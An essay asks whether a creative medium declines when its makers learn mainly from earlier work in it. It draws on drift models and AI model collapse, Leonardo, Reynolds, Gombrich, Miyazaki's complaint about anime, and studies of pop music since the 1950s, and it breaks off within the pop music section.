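# Does creative and intellectual quality decline when a medium feeds on itself?

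## The question and a simple model of copying

People who work in an established medium learn mostly from earlier work in it. Painters study paintings, songwriters listen to songs, and scientists read papers. Critics have long argued over whether a medium declines when its makers look at little else. Leonardo da Vinci, in *On the history of painting*, held that painting deteriorates from age to age when painters have no standard but earlier paintings. Machine learning researchers began asking a similar question when AI-generated text and pictures started to appear in the training data of later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports that such models lose the rare items of the original data first, and calls the degradation model collapse. A critic who thinks painting has declined and a researcher who finds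 rare items missing may be describing different problems, so we need a few definitions to compare their claims.

A medium here means a body of works or texts whose makers learn from earlier items in it. Oil painting is a medium in this sense, and so is the collection of text on which a company trains a language model. In a closed loop, each generation learns only from the output of the generation before. Hardly any human medium is closed in this way, since painters, for example, also learn by observing the world. But researchers can build a closed loop in a laboratory, and this extreme case is useful because it isolates the effect of copying.

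Grounding is contact with something outside the medium that supplies new material or shows that a work or claim is wrong. Arguments about decline often fail to distinguish these two functions. A botanical illustrator who travels abroad and draws a plant that no earlier book contains gives botanical illustration fresh input, meaning material that nobody copied from the medium itself. An illustrator who stays at home and compares an old plate with a living specimen might instead notice that the drawn leaf has too many lobes. This adds no new material, but it stops a mistake that might have been copied from book to book. The specimen serves as a check, which is a means of selection. Selection is any process that keeps some items and drops others for a reason, so critics, markets, experiments and spam filters all select.

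Either service can exist without the other. Dice can supply a composer with sequences of notes that nobody has tried, but the composer can't learn from the dice which ones are worth keeping. A program that checks mathematical proofs will reject a false one but doesn't produce new ones.

"Decline" can likewise refer to a change in accuracy, diversity or quality. Accuracy is how closely an item matches what it is supposed to describe or reproduce. Diversity is how much the items in a medium differ from one another. Quality is how good the items are by some standard, which somebody has to choose. A thousand correct copies of one map are accurate but not diverse, and a shelf of bad novels can still be very diverse. Quality and diversity can even move in opposite directions under the same procedure. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models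 Go MAD*, using image generators trained on their predecessors' pictures. When the researchers biased each generator toward its more polished output, the pictures stayed realistic, but their variety shrank faster than it did without the bias.

### Random copying

Population genetics has a simple model of how copying alone affects diversity. Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher introduced it around 1930 to describe genetic drift, which is chance changes in how common each gene variant is. The model is called neutral because no variant has an advantage. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, applied it to first names, the decoration on prehistoric pots, and citations between patents.

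In the model, a medium holds N works. Each of N new makers picks one of those works at random, with every work equally likely, and copies it perfectly. Some works may be copied several times, and others may not be copied at all. The N copies then replace the old works, and the next round of makers copies from them.

Let H stand for diversity, measured as the chance that two works picked at random from the medium differ. Take any two works in the new generation. With probability 1/N their makers copied the same original, in which case the two are identical. Otherwise the makers copied two separate works, and those differ with probability H. So the expected diversity of the new generation is

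H × (1 − 1/N),

and after t generations it is the starting value times (1 − 1/N)^t. With N = 100, each generation loses 1% of the diversity that remains. That sounds harmless, but after 100 generations only about 37% is left, and after 500 less than 1%. A medium of 1,000 works loses diversity ten times more slowly and still has about 90% after 100 generations. Size buys time without changing where the process ends. Once every copy of a work has gone, no maker can copy it again, so eventually the descendants of a single work fill the whole medium. In a textbook simulation with 100 individuals and 1,000 time steps, from *Chapter 7 Multiple traits models*, a single variant typically takes over before the run is out.

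H understates the loss of rare items because it depends mostly on the common ones. If 100 works are all different, one round of copying lowers H only from 100% to 99%, but about 37 of the works disappear, since the probability that none of the 100 makers copies a given work is 0.99^100. The losses fall on the tail, the rare items in a distribution. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the general rule for words in a body of text: a word with frequency p is missing from a new batch of M words with probability (1 − p)^M. In a batch of 100, a word with a 1% share has a 37% chance of dropping out, and a word with a 10% share has a chance of about one in 40,000.

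This happens even without a bias against rare items. Each item's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, but chance moves the actual shares up and down. An item that starts near zero is the most likely to reach zero, and then it stays there.

This can happen even if the makers don't copy individual works. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2012) describes a chain of learners who each estimate a pattern from their teacher's output and then produce new output from that estimate. It compares this to flipping a biased coin repeatedly, estimating the bias from the results, and flipping a new coin with that bias. Eventually a run comes up all heads or all tails, and every later coin in the chain always lands on that side. The simplest mathematical case in the paper by Shumailov and colleagues, published twelve years later, is the same process.

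Suppose each work in the model has a fixed quality score. Makers choose what to copy without regard to the score, so good and bad works are equally likely to gain or lose copies, and the expected average score never changes. But if the model starts with 100 different works, the best has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing, as does the worst. Random copying therefore makes the medium less varied but, on average, no worse. For the art to get worse, as Leonardo claimed, something else must happen, such as copies falling short of their originals.

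### Letting new works in

The loop stops being closed if some makers invent instead of copying. Let a share m of each generation be new works, each different from everything before it. Copying still removes diversity at a rate of H/N per generation. The new works put some back: the chance that at least one of two randomly chosen works is new is about 2m, and a new work differs from any other, so the gain is about 2m × (1 − H), where 1 − H is the share of pairs that would otherwise have matched. Diversity settles where loss and gain are equal, which gives

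H = 2Nm / (1 + 2Nm).

For N = 100 and m = 0.01, each generation has one new work and 99 copies, yet diversity settles at two thirds.

Diversity depends on the number of new works per generation, not their share of the medium, because N and m enter the formula only as the product Nm, which is that number. One new work per generation holds diversity at the same two thirds in a medium of a million works as in a medium of a hundred. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, derived a matching result for AI models that learn from a parent model's output plus some verified real data. As long as the real samples are a small minority, one per generation preserves about two thirds of the diversity of the real data and ten preserve 95%, however much model output surrounds them. Diversity rises smoothly with the number of new works, so there is no threshold at which a loop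 becomes safe, and quoting a minimum share of real data means choosing, knowingly or not, how much diversity is enough.

A small amount of fresh input can keep a medium looking varied while specific rare items disappear for good. Gilestro's outside source is a fixed body of real data, and a particular rare fact comes back only if a sample happens to contain it. If an item makes up one in ten thousand of the real data, drawing ten thousand real samples per generation gives it only about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in that generation. Even if it appears, it can be lost again in the next round of copying.

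### What the model leaves out

Bentley and colleagues found that the neutral model fits some cultural records well. In a sample of 6.3 million Americans from the 1990 census, a few first names were very common and thousands were rare, in about the proportions that random copying with some invention produces. Farmers in the Merzbach valley in western Germany decorated their pots with 35 recognizable motifs between about 5300 and 4850 BC. The number of motifs in use rose and fell with the number of occupied houses, as the model predicts when a population grows and shrinks. Patents fitted less well, perhaps because patent law requires applicants to cite relevant earlier inventions.

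A good fit is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, and Bentley and colleagues themselves recommend it mainly as a null hypothesis against which to test other explanations. Later work on the same kinds of data mostly went against the model. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, concluded that deterministic forces govern the rise and fall of baby names almost entirely, even though the mix of common and rare names at any moment resembles pure drift. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, review this and similar findings, including that names that catch on fast also go out of fashion fast, which random copying would not produce. They also report that a statistical test of changes over time rejected random copying for the Merzbach pots. So finding out why a medium is as varied as it is takes data over time or an experiment, because a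 snapshot of its variety can't reveal the cause.

The most obvious omission is selection. Parents don't choose names at random, and editors don't accept papers at random. Riis added selection to a simple text generator that chooses each word by looking at the few words before it. When writers publish whatever the generator tends to produce, the public text gradually loses every pattern too long for the generator to reproduce. When they select for quality, correctness or novelty, longer patterns can survive indefinitely. But the effect depends on the selection criterion. In a demonstration on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis favored continuations that the generator could keep extending with word sequences it had already learned, and the text became more repetitive.

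The makers in the model also copy perfectly and have no habits, whereas real copiers tend toward some results over others. Billiard and Alvergne describe a case where this bias comes from eyesight alone. People can't see differences in size below about 3%, so when they copy an object by eye, their errors are proportional to its size. A model by Hamilton and Buchanan shows that objects copied this way should shrink over the generations, even if nobody prefers small ones. Neural networks are biased too. Gilestro found that some networks spread probability onto items they had never seen and lost diversity more slowly than random copying would, while an image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost it faster. A bias can also be toward order. In the mathematical model of *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, generations of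 learners trained on generated data can settle on a structured set of data instead of degrading.

The model also assumes that each generation discards the last. Museums and libraries keep old work, and a painter today can copy a fresco from 1430 as easily as last year's prizewinner. In Riis's equations, replacing a tenth of the text in circulation each generation instead of all of it, with a new batch of the same size, cuts the variance of the random swings in a word's share to a hundredth. This greatly slows the losses but adds nothing new.

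The model does not include quality, except as a label one can attach afterward, so we cannot use a formula for H to tell whether songs or paintings got worse.

Each of these omissions is a way in which a real medium can escape the fate of the closed loop, or meet a different one. Which of them applies is a matter of fact in each case, and comes down to four questions:

1. What new material enters from outside, and how much of it per generation?
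2. What selects among the works, and does it reward something the makers can't simply agree on among themselves, such as whether an experiment works?
3. Does old material stay available to later makers, or does new material replace it?
4. Was the thing that changed accuracy, diversity or quality, and how did anyone measure it?

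## Painters who copy painters, and anime made by its fans

Leonardo da Vinci supported his warning about painting with a short history of art. He wrote that the painters who came after the Romans always imitated each other, so their art got worse from age to age. In his account, the Florentine painter Giotto, who died in 1337, ended that decline. Giotto grew up in the mountains with only goats for company, drew them on rocks, went on to draw all the animals of the region, and eventually surpassed the masters of his own time and of many earlier ages. Afterward everyone copied existing pictures, and painting declined again. Leonardo wrote that this second decline lasted "from century to century", but Masaccio, the young Florentine he credited with showing painters the way back to nature, painted his frescoes less than ninety years after Giotto's death.

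In another note, Leonardo explains why copying should make painting worse. An imaginary opponent, the Adversary, recommends that beginners practice by drawing other masters' compositions. Leonardo replies that this works if the masters are good, but that good ones are rare and most pictures imitate nature "with great deterioration". In the random copying model, copies are perfect, whereas Leonardo expects each copy to lose something. If each copy keeps nine tenths of the accuracy of the picture it was made from, the tenth copy in a row keeps about 35% of the original's. Accuracy here means likeness to the visible world, which is how Leonardo judges a picture.

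### Did painting decline?

The famous story that Giotto learned straight from nature, by drawing goats as a boy, is a legend compiled from older stories. Schwarz and Theis (2023), in *Giotto the Painter*, trace it to the sculptor Lorenzo Ghiberti, who wrote in the late 1440s, more than a century after Giotto's death. In Ghiberti's version, the painter Cimabue is on his way to Bologna when he sees Giotto, a poor man's son, drawing a sheep on a stone, and takes him on as a pupil. Ghiberti probably adapted the child who draws animals from a Milanese humanist's account of a different painter, Michelino da Besozzo. The father's poverty may come from what Ghiberti had heard about his own grandfather, a farm worker in the same area. An earlier commentary on Dante doesn't mention sheep and says Giotto came to Cimabue's workshop from a wool weaver's.

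Giotto was probably the son of a Florentine blacksmith, according to *The Cambridge Companion to Giotto* (Derbes and Sandona, 2004), and several innovations that historians used to credit to him appear earlier in the work of painters in Rome. He also studied ancient sculpture. His predecessors had copied ancient figures into their pictures largely unchanged, and on one contributor's reading, Giotto was the first to rework them into something new. But he also observed the world closely. In the Arena Chapel in Padua, which he painted around 1303 to 1305, he included many species of tiny plants and modeled the comet in the Adoration of the Magi on Halley's. A priest whose hairline is receding in one scene is nearly bald in another set ten years later. Leonardo was right that Giotto studied the world, but Giotto learned from other art too, so Leonardo was wrong to treat the two as alternatives.

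The long decline before Giotto is doubtful for another reason. Leonardo inherited the idea of it from writers of the previous century and a half. Schwarz and Theis trace the underlying idea to the poet Petrarch, who in the mid-1300s described the centuries after antiquity as a dark, empty interval. That judgment assumes that medieval painters were trying and failing to do what Roman painters did, but many had other aims. According to the National Gallery of Art's *Icons*, the Council of Nicaea ruled in 787 that the honor a worshipper pays to an image passes to the holy figure it represents. Worshippers had to recognize the saint, so painters had good reason to keep to a familiar type.

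Some Byzantine artists tried to make images seem alive without aiming for likeness. Pentcheva (2010), in *The Sensual Icon*, describes enamelled gold and silver icons whose hammered surfaces flickered as drafts and the worshipper's breath moved the candle flames. The changing shadows seemed to animate the saint's eyes. Pentcheva calls this aim "liveliness", as opposed to the "lifelikeness" that Renaissance artists pursued. Her argument concerns luxury metal reliefs, which are only part of what Leonardo dismissed, but it shows that his standard is a poor fit for some of the art in his period of decline. Even by that standard, the decline was uneven. According to The New Criterion, frescoes that scholars have recently reconsidered, together with icons from St. Catherine's Monastery at Mount Sinai, show that Byzantine painters arrived at Cimabue's and Giotto's innovations centuries before them.

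The evidence for a relapse after Giotto is also weak. Ambrogio Lorenzetti painted a broad view of town and countryside in Siena's town hall in 1338 and 1339, just after Giotto's death, and it was clearly not a copy of existing pictures. Where painting did turn stiffer later in the century, the Black Death of 1348 could explain the change instead. The art historian Millard Meiss argued in 1951 that the plague pushed patrons and painters toward more remote and forbidding holy figures, though scholars have since redated some of the key works to before the plague. In the later recovery, Masaccio drew not only on nature but also on neighboring arts, which gave painting fresh input. He took perspective from the architect Filippo Brunelleschi and learned from Donatello's sculpture.

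This leaves Leonardo without a clear case in which painters copied each other, changed nothing else, and got worse as a result.

### What Leonardo told his students

Leonardo da Vinci had beginners copy other artists before drawing from nature. In his course of study for a young painter, the student learns perspective and the proportions of objects, then copies a good master "to accustom himself to fine forms". Next he draws from nature to confirm the rules he has learned, looks at works by various masters, and finally gets into the habit of working on his own. In another note, the student begins with drawings by good masters, moves on to sculpture, and only then draws from natural models.

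Leonardo warns against taking other painters' work as a "standard". A painter may still learn forms from paintings, as long as he doesn't judge his own work only by comparing it with them. Studying nature lets him check whether what his master taught is true, and it gives him new subjects. "He who can go to the fountain does not go to the water-jar," Leonardo writes. He tells students to watch people in streets, squares and fields, jot down each pose in a few lines, with an O for a head and a straight or bent line for an arm, and work the notes up at home.

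Leonardo's own training fits the course of study better than the warning. He spent years in the workshop of the painter and sculptor Andrea del Verrocchio. Giorgio Vasari, who published his lives of the Italian artists in 1550, also lists him among the many artists who went to study Masaccio's frescoes in Florence, the same paintings Leonardo cited as proof that one should learn from nature.

### The argument over imitation

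Writers in eighteenth-century England took up the same dispute and argued both sides more strongly. In *Conjectures on Original Composition* (1759), the poet Edward Young divided works into those that imitate nature, which he called originals, and those that imitate authors. He argued that originals extend what literature covers, while imitations add books without adding knowledge, because they duplicate earlier works that may have been better.

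Young thought originals are few because famous works take up our attention, prejudice us in favor of their authors' abilities over our own, and have reputations that scare us off trying. Keeping old works slows a medium's loss of diversity, but if Young is right about writers' psychology, it also discourages new work and so reduces the supply of fresh input. He also noticed that many Roman authors who imitated Greek ones still seem original to us because most of the Greek works have disappeared. Modern imitators are easier to recognize because printing keeps the works they imitate in circulation.

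Young wanted writers to read the ancients closely and then shut them out while writing. He thought they should imitate Homer's method, which was to go to nature, rather than the *Iliad* itself. "The less we copy the renowned Antients," he wrote, "we shall resemble them the more." In a much-quoted passage he asked why people who are born originals die as copies, and blamed the habit of imitation, which he said takes over as soon as we are old enough to form it.

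The Royal Academy's *Sixth Discourse* is the fullest statement of the other side. It is a lecture that the painter Joshua Reynolds, the academy's president, gave to its students in December 1774. Reynolds claimed that imitation, by which he meant the lifelong study of many other artists, is the only source of variety and "even originality of invention". He argued that an artist needs materials to invent with, and that one who refuses to take any from others will soon be imitating himself. He had met one such painter in Rome, a man famous throughout Europe who boasted that he hadn't set foot in the Vatican, with its Raphaels, for fifteen years.

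Other artists' work is also better material than raw nature in one respect, because someone has already chosen what to include. A great painter has spent a career deciding what in nature is worth painting and how, and a student who examines the paintings benefits from those decisions. A student who draws on several masters can combine strengths that were not all present in any one of them. Reynolds compared this combination to Corinthian brass, a valuable alloy that, according to legend, formed when metals melted together in a burning city.

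Reynolds attached the condition that a painter must imitate many models. His example was Raphael, who began by imitating his teacher Perugino so closely that their works are hard to tell apart. Raphael then took outline from Michelangelo and color from Leonardo and Fra Bartolommeo, studied every ancient work within reach, and employed people to draw what was in Greece. In the lecture, Reynolds criticized painters who follow one master and named more than a dozen of them. One problem is that a follower can't overtake the person he follows. Another is that an artist's peculiarities catch the eye first, and Reynolds considered nearly all peculiarities to be defects, so the student of a single master tends to pick up the faults. Copying in this case loses information and is also biased toward whatever is most conspicuous.

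Reynolds also predicted decline, but his prediction was nearly the reverse of Leonardo's. He said the arts would "relapse into barbarism" when artists stopped studying the works of the ancients. Neither man had evidence that would satisfy a skeptic. Reynolds chose his own examples of success and failure and judged them by the taste of his academy. He put Jacob Jordaens among the servile imitators of Rubens, and thought Jan Steen could have joined the greatest artists if he had lived in Rome instead of Leiden. Museums now treat both as major painters in their own right. Reynolds knew that such standards change. He said that when art was young, people called it genius just to draw a likeness, and that once anyone could learn to do that, they kept the word for something else.

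The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Lancaster University's *Leonardo da Vinci on Masaccio* contrasts Leonardo's account of the painter with that of Reynolds, who accepted Masaccio's importance but stressed that painters need to learn from each other. Yet Reynolds also called nature the fountain "which alone is inexhaustible", nearly Leonardo's own image, and told students to study it attentively, "but always with those masters in your company". The two sides still disagree about whether painters should study the masters alongside nature. Young thought the masters get in the way of seeing, while Reynolds thought they teach painters to see.

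Literature makes the dispute harder, because a poem has no model that it must resemble. In *Anatomy of Criticism*, the Canadian critic Northrop Frye (1957) argued that poems can only be made out of other poems, and novels out of other novels. A poet may take subject matter from life, but can learn the form of a sonnet or a tragedy only from earlier writing. Milton's "Lycidas" mourns a real man who drowned in the Irish Sea, but it is a pastoral elegy, with shepherds and a procession of mourners, in a tradition that goes back through Virgil to Theocritus. Frye thought originality drives a writer deeper into convention. If he was right, a literature made entirely of borrowed forms can still take in new subject matter with every poem, so counting its borrowings reveals little about whether it is declining.

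### Gombrich's answer

Ernst Gombrich, an Austrian-born art historian who worked in London, combined the two positions in *Art and Illusion* (1960). He asked why likeness in painting has a history, when Egyptians had the same eyes as Florentines. He answered that nobody can simply transcribe a view onto a flat surface. A painter has to begin with a schema, a learned formula for a kind of thing, such as an oval with guidelines for a head. The schema comes from a teacher, a pattern book or other pictures. The painter draws it, compares it with the subject and changes what doesn't match. Gombrich's phrase for this is "making comes before matching". The next generation starts from the corrected version, so likeness builds up slowly through a mixture of copying and looking.

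Both sides of the quarrel are partly right. A painter without a schema has nothing to correct, which is Reynolds's point about the barren mind. But if nobody compares the schema with the subject itself, painters go on copying its errors, which is Leonardo's point about standards. Gombrich's best-known example is the rhinoceros in Albrecht Dürer's 1515 woodcut. Dürer had never seen a rhinoceros and worked from a report and a sketch. He gave the animal something like a suit of armor, and illustrators repeated the armor for more than two centuries. In 1790 the Scottish traveler James Bruce published a picture of an African rhinoceros, criticized Dürer's errors, and assured readers that his own picture was drawn from life. Yet it still shows the armor plates, which the African animal lacks.

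Bruce had a rhinoceros to look at and wanted to be accurate, but the inherited picture still influenced his, which suggests that contact with nature is not enough. An inherited schema can also help an artist. John Constable copied a set of skies by an older artist, Alexander Cozens, in which the clouds were little more than formulas. He later painted the sky outdoors many times, noting the weather. In Gombrich's view, the formulas gave Constable possibilities to look for.

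Painters correct a schema only if they or their patrons want a closer match, which undermines much of Leonardo's history. A medieval painter who needed a recognizable Saint Peter could use the formula unchanged, and this was no failure of observation. Gombrich's account thus explains gains in accuracy but mostly doesn't address quality, unless one thinks a closer likeness is a better picture. Some philosophers doubted even the gains in accuracy. Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that what looks realistic depends largely on which conventions of depiction a viewer is used to. Gombrich resisted this. The rhinoceros example supports him, since anyone can check whether the animal has plates, but it is harder to say how one would check the expression on a face.

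### Miyazaki's complaint

A designer can draw an animated character from a schema without correcting it against a real person. For example, audiences accept large eyes and a small nose as a girl's face, so the designer need not compare the drawing with a girl. In a 2014 interview, Hayao Miyazaki, the director of *Spirited Away* and co-founder of Studio Ghibli, complained that his industry had stopped making this comparison. While sketching a young girl, he said that an artist can design such a character only by recognizing her as someone who could really be alive. "If you don't spend time watching real people, you can't do this." He said that almost all Japanese animation has hardly any basis in observing people. He described its makers as people who cannot bear to look at others, and said this was why the industry is full of otaku, a word he used critically for obsessive and very knowledgeable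 fans, especially of anime and manga.

The English wording comes from SoraNews24, a news site about Japan, which translated it from screen captures posted by the Japanese website Golden Times. SoraNews24 did not name the program. The Escapist's *Hayao Miyazaki* called it a television interview but drew on the same report, so the two articles amount to one source. That is enough evidence for the gist of what Miyazaki said, but not for an argument that depends on his exact words or their context.

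Miyazaki's complaint is nearly the same as Leonardo's five centuries earlier, except that it concerns observing people rather than goats. It also has the same gap. Miyazaki himself learned from earlier animation, and has credited the Soviet film *The Snow Queen* (1957) as an important influence. So his complaint has to be that animators study nothing but animation. This is a factual claim about how several thousand people work, and he gave no evidence for it beyond his own long experience of the industry. That experience is worth something, but he was 73 and comparing the generation after him with his own.

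### Characters from a database

The Japanese cultural critic Hiroki Azuma had already described, from the audience's side, how a medium might build new work from its own parts. *Otaku and AI* (Bai, 2025) summarizes his account from *Otaku: Japan's Database Animals*. It begins with the weakening of what he calls the grand narrative, the shared story about progress, nation or reason that once held a society together. Without it, Azuma argues, otaku care less about the large story behind a work and more about its elements, such as a hairstyle, a costume, a way of speaking, a personality or an occupation. Fans learn to recognize these elements across series, games, novels and figurines, and come to share a mental catalogue of them, which Azuma calls the database. Companies assemble new characters from elements that fans already like. Fans then draw and write their own versions, adding to the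 catalogue from which the next character comes. Because the supposed original is often assembled from earlier elements too, Azuma describes the whole process as "a chain of infinite imitations and piracy".

One of his examples is Di Gi Charat, a mascot that a chain of anime shops introduced in 1998. She has cat ears, bells, a maid's outfit and green hair, all features that fans already enjoyed elsewhere. She had no story until after she became popular.

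A database of this kind makes diversity hard to measure. If a character has ten features and the catalogue lists ten options for each, ten billion different characters are possible, so the number of distinct characters could keep rising without any new options being added. Someone who sees enormous variety in anime and someone who sees the same girl over and over may be watching the same shows. Reynolds would have approved of the recombination, but Miyazaki objects that all the elements come from drawings.

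Bai reads Azuma as valuing what fans do as another way of making and enjoying culture, not as lamenting a decline, and says the word "animal" in his title is no insult to them. Bai also questions the premise that every society has lost its grand narrative. To see the database in practice, Bai collected 185 Twitter posts about Waifu Labs, a website that has generated anime portraits since 2019 with an AI system trained on a large archive of anime images. Some users only collected portraits, including one who gathered more than 6,000 in two weeks, while others redrew them as new artwork. Bai acknowledges that the sample leans toward enthusiasts, but this doesn't affect the broader point that fans were assembling characters from stock elements before a machine did it for them.

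### Evangelion, and other explanations

*Neon Genesis Evangelion* suggests that fans who draw on other anime can make good anime. Hideaki Anno, who directed the 1995 television series, was a self-described otaku, and his studio, Gainax, grew out of a group of fans who made animated shorts for science fiction conventions. The series, in which teenagers pilot giant humanoid machines against mysterious attackers, borrows heavily from earlier robot shows, monster films and the superhero series *Ultraman*. It won a major Japanese science fiction prize, the Nihon SF Taisho, and many critics count it among the best anime ever made. Miyazaki apparently did not object to working with Anno. Anno had animated one of the most admired sequences in Miyazaki's *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, and Miyazaki cast him as the voice of the hero in *The Wind Rises*, which came out the year before the interview.

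*Evangelion* is only one great series, so it can't show that the anime industry is healthy, and it drew on more than other anime. Anno wrote that he had spent the previous four years as a broken man, unable to do anything, and the characters' misery draws on his own. A defender of Miyazaki could say that Anno had closely observed a person, himself. Still, the series rules out the strong form of the complaint, that dense reference is itself the fault. It better fits Frye's account of new content in inherited forms.

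The influence of the pilot Rei Ayanami fits Azuma's account. Pale, blue-haired and almost expressionless, she was an unusual heroine in 1995. Azuma observed that characters like her then multiplied, until copying had made her traits stock entries in the catalogue.

Even if anime has become more repetitive, the cause may be money rather than what its makers read and watch. Production committees pay for most series. These are groups of companies, typically including a publisher, a broadcaster and a merchandise or music firm, that share the cost and the rights. A committee spreads the risk of a flop, but each member still has reasons to prefer a property that has already sold in another form. Merchandise also favors familiar designs, because a character who has to sell as a figurine needs features that buyers recognize across a shop. Television anime has depended on merchandise since *Astro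 Boy* in 1963, whose producers sold the episodes for less than they cost to make and counted on other income. These commercial pressures would remain even if designers drew from real people.

The critic Ryota Fujitsu emphasizes the market as a whole. As Automaton summarizes him in *Anime's growing commoditization*, he argues that viewers with endless alternatives drop a show quickly and choose by what they want to avoid. Streaming companies and advertisers have used data on when viewers leave to standardize safer formulas, and anime may come under pressure to do the same. This is strong selection for keeping the audience through the first few minutes, and it would narrow the range of shows even if animators had never watched anime themselves.

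Working conditions could also help produce the staffing that Miyazaki complained about. Serdar Yegulalp, who largely agrees with him, suggested on the website Ganriki that low-level jobs in anime are so punishing that only the most devoted fans stay in them. He put turnover at about 90% over two years but gave no source, so the figure is no better than a guess. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would mean that the industry fills up with otaku because it treats people badly. Animators on such schedules would also have little time to observe how real people move, such as children running in a park.

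Yegulalp mainly worries that when anime's makers and audience are fans of the same things, the audience can no longer judge the work from outside, because it learned its taste from the medium it is judging. That would be a serious problem, but his own example is evidence against it. He thought only an inward-looking fandom could support *Meganebu!*, a 2013 series about a high school club for boys who wear glasses, but by his account it sold dismally, so the audience did reject at least one such show.

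The evidence about both anime and painting is testimony and criticism. Miyazaki's remark, Azuma's theory and the essays around them include no count of how many designs come from observation, and no comparison of series from one decade to the next. Researchers could use fan archives that label pictures by hair, costume and expression to check whether the stock of traits has shrunk or only been reshuffled. That would answer a question about diversity. To show that fans caused a decline in quality, researchers would also have to compare studios that hire them with studios that don't, under the same kind of committee and the same deadlines, and find judges who hadn't all grown up on the same shows.

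## Popular songs and films since the 1950s

Several critics have made a complaint like Miyazaki's about popular culture as a whole. In *Retromania* (2011), the music critic Simon Reynolds argued that pop had become absorbed in its own past. Pop had seen revivals before, as when punk drew on the garage rock of the 1960s and bands such as Green Day brought punk back in the 1990s. But Reynolds thought the cycle was getting faster, and called the 2000s "about every other previous decade happening again all at once" (quoted in Flexer's survey of the research, *On computational approaches to Pop music culture*, 2026).

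The British cultural theorist Mark Fisher predicted in 2014 that people would very soon recognize the years since about 2003 as "the worst period for (popular) culture since the 1950s". *Is the Twenty-First Century a Creative Void?*, an essay on the debate, calls this an odd claim, since the 1950s produced rock and roll, major breakthroughs in jazz and *Singin' in the Rain*. The culture writer W. David Marx made the case again in *Blank Space* (2025), a history of the century so far. The Harvard Gazette article *You're not the only one who's bored* (2025) quotes him as seeing "a conspicuous blank space where art and creativity used to be". In *Is Culture Dead?*, an interview with Marx, Peirson-Hagger gives a testable version of Marx's thesis, which is that invention has slowed while production has stayed constant.

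Songs from the same year may have become more alike, which is a loss of diversity. New songs may also differ less from old ones than they once did, which is Simon Reynolds's complaint. A chart of faithful revivals from six different decades would be diverse without being new, so researchers have to measure diversity and novelty separately.

### The sound of pop

*Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Serrà, Corral and colleagues, 2012), one of the largest studies, seems at first to support the critics. It analyzed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010. For each beat, the researchers noted which of the twelve notes of the scale were sounding, which allows 4,096 possible combinations. They then counted how often each combination occurred and which ones followed it. The ranking of combinations from most to least common hardly changed in fifty years. The average correlation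 between the rankings for any two years was 0.97, where 1 would mean the same order.

The transitions between combinations changed more. Serrà and colleagues mapped them as a network, linking two combinations wherever one followed the other. Two combinations linked to the same third one were often linked to each other, but this became less common, and the clustering coefficient, which measures it, fell from 0.65 to 0.45. They concluded that musicians were keeping to fewer, more conventional transitions. This conclusion is a matter of interpretation, because the typical combination had links to four others throughout the period.

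Timbre, the quality that distinguishes a guitar from a synthesizer playing the same note, became more uniform in pop music after 1965 as songs relied more on the most common timbres. Those timbres often differed from one period to another, so pop's sound kept changing even as the variety of timbres shrank. Recordings also got louder, by about 9 decibels at the median, which listeners hear as almost twice as loud.

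Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of popular music*, studied only hits and found no lasting loss of variety. They analyzed 30-second clips of 17,094 songs, 86% of those that entered the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, between 1960 and 2010. Software sorted the chord changes and timbres into 16 recurring "topics", such as dominant-seventh chords or "piano, orchestra, harmonic", and described each song as a mixture of them. Of their four measures of diversity, the two that changed most fell to a low around 1986, when drum machines and loud guitars dominated the chart. A study ending that year would have found steady homogenization, but both measures then rose to their highest level in the early 2000s.

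Mauch and colleagues also measured how fast the chart changed from one quarter to the next, and found bursts of change around 1964, 1983 and 1991. The 1991 burst was the largest and came with the rise of rap. Its exact date may be unreliable, because Billboard switched that November from reports by shops and radio stations to electronic counts. Flexer adds that other researchers have questioned the method used to find the bursts.

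Oramas and colleagues extended the record in 2025, as Flexer reports, with more than 21,000 Hot 100 songs from 1958 to 2022. They used experts' ratings of each song on 58 attributes instead of software. They found major changes in 1964, 1983 and 2016, and smaller ones in 1991 and 2007. The 2016 change falls in the middle of the period Marx calls a blank space, so it is hard to argue that pop stood still. But a burst of change doesn't necessarily mean that musicians invented something new, since a sudden revival of an older style would also register as change. Mauch and colleagues saw signs of such revivals. Loud guitars peaked in 1966 and again in 1985, and the piano-and-orchestra sound of the 1970s came back in the 2000s.

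The two big studies disagree partly because they sampled different music. A chart contains only what sold or got airplay in one country. Serrà and colleagues used the Million Song Dataset, which Flexer classes as a convenience sample, a collection of what the researchers could get. If such a collection has more metal from one decade and more folk from another, that difference may look like a change in pop.

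Parmer and Ahn (2019), in *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music*, used the same dataset to compare the complexity of Hot 100 songs with that of songs sampled at random from it. By this measure, hits were no more alike in pitch or rhythm than they had been fifty years earlier, but they were more alike in loudness. Timbre grew more complex across the whole dataset but not in the hits. So studying only the charts can miss a change in other music, and two teams can get different answers from one dataset by measuring different features.

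### Simpler melodies and more repetitive lyrics

Melodies have clearly become simpler, at least at the top of the chart. In *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody based on U.S. charts*, Hamilton and Pearce (2024) used hand transcriptions of the main melodies of the five biggest US songs of each year from 1950 to 2023. They tracked eight features, including the average jump between notes and how hard each note is to predict from the ones before it. They found two breaks, around 1975 and 2000, and pitch and rhythm became more predictable at both. Before 1975, melodies had about 1.8 notes per second, and two thirds of the notes lay within a range of about seven semitones. Since 2000, the figures have been 2.8 notes per second and five and a half semitones.

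Melodies may have become simpler partly because a singer who fits in more notes per second has less room for wide leaps. Hamilton and Pearce suggest that musicians also simplified melody as they made other parts of the music more complex. Musicians in the 1950s were limited to the sounds of physical instruments, while a laptop now offers millions of sounds. Hamilton and Pearce stress that their results don't show that recent music is bad, and that five songs a year can't represent popular music as a whole.

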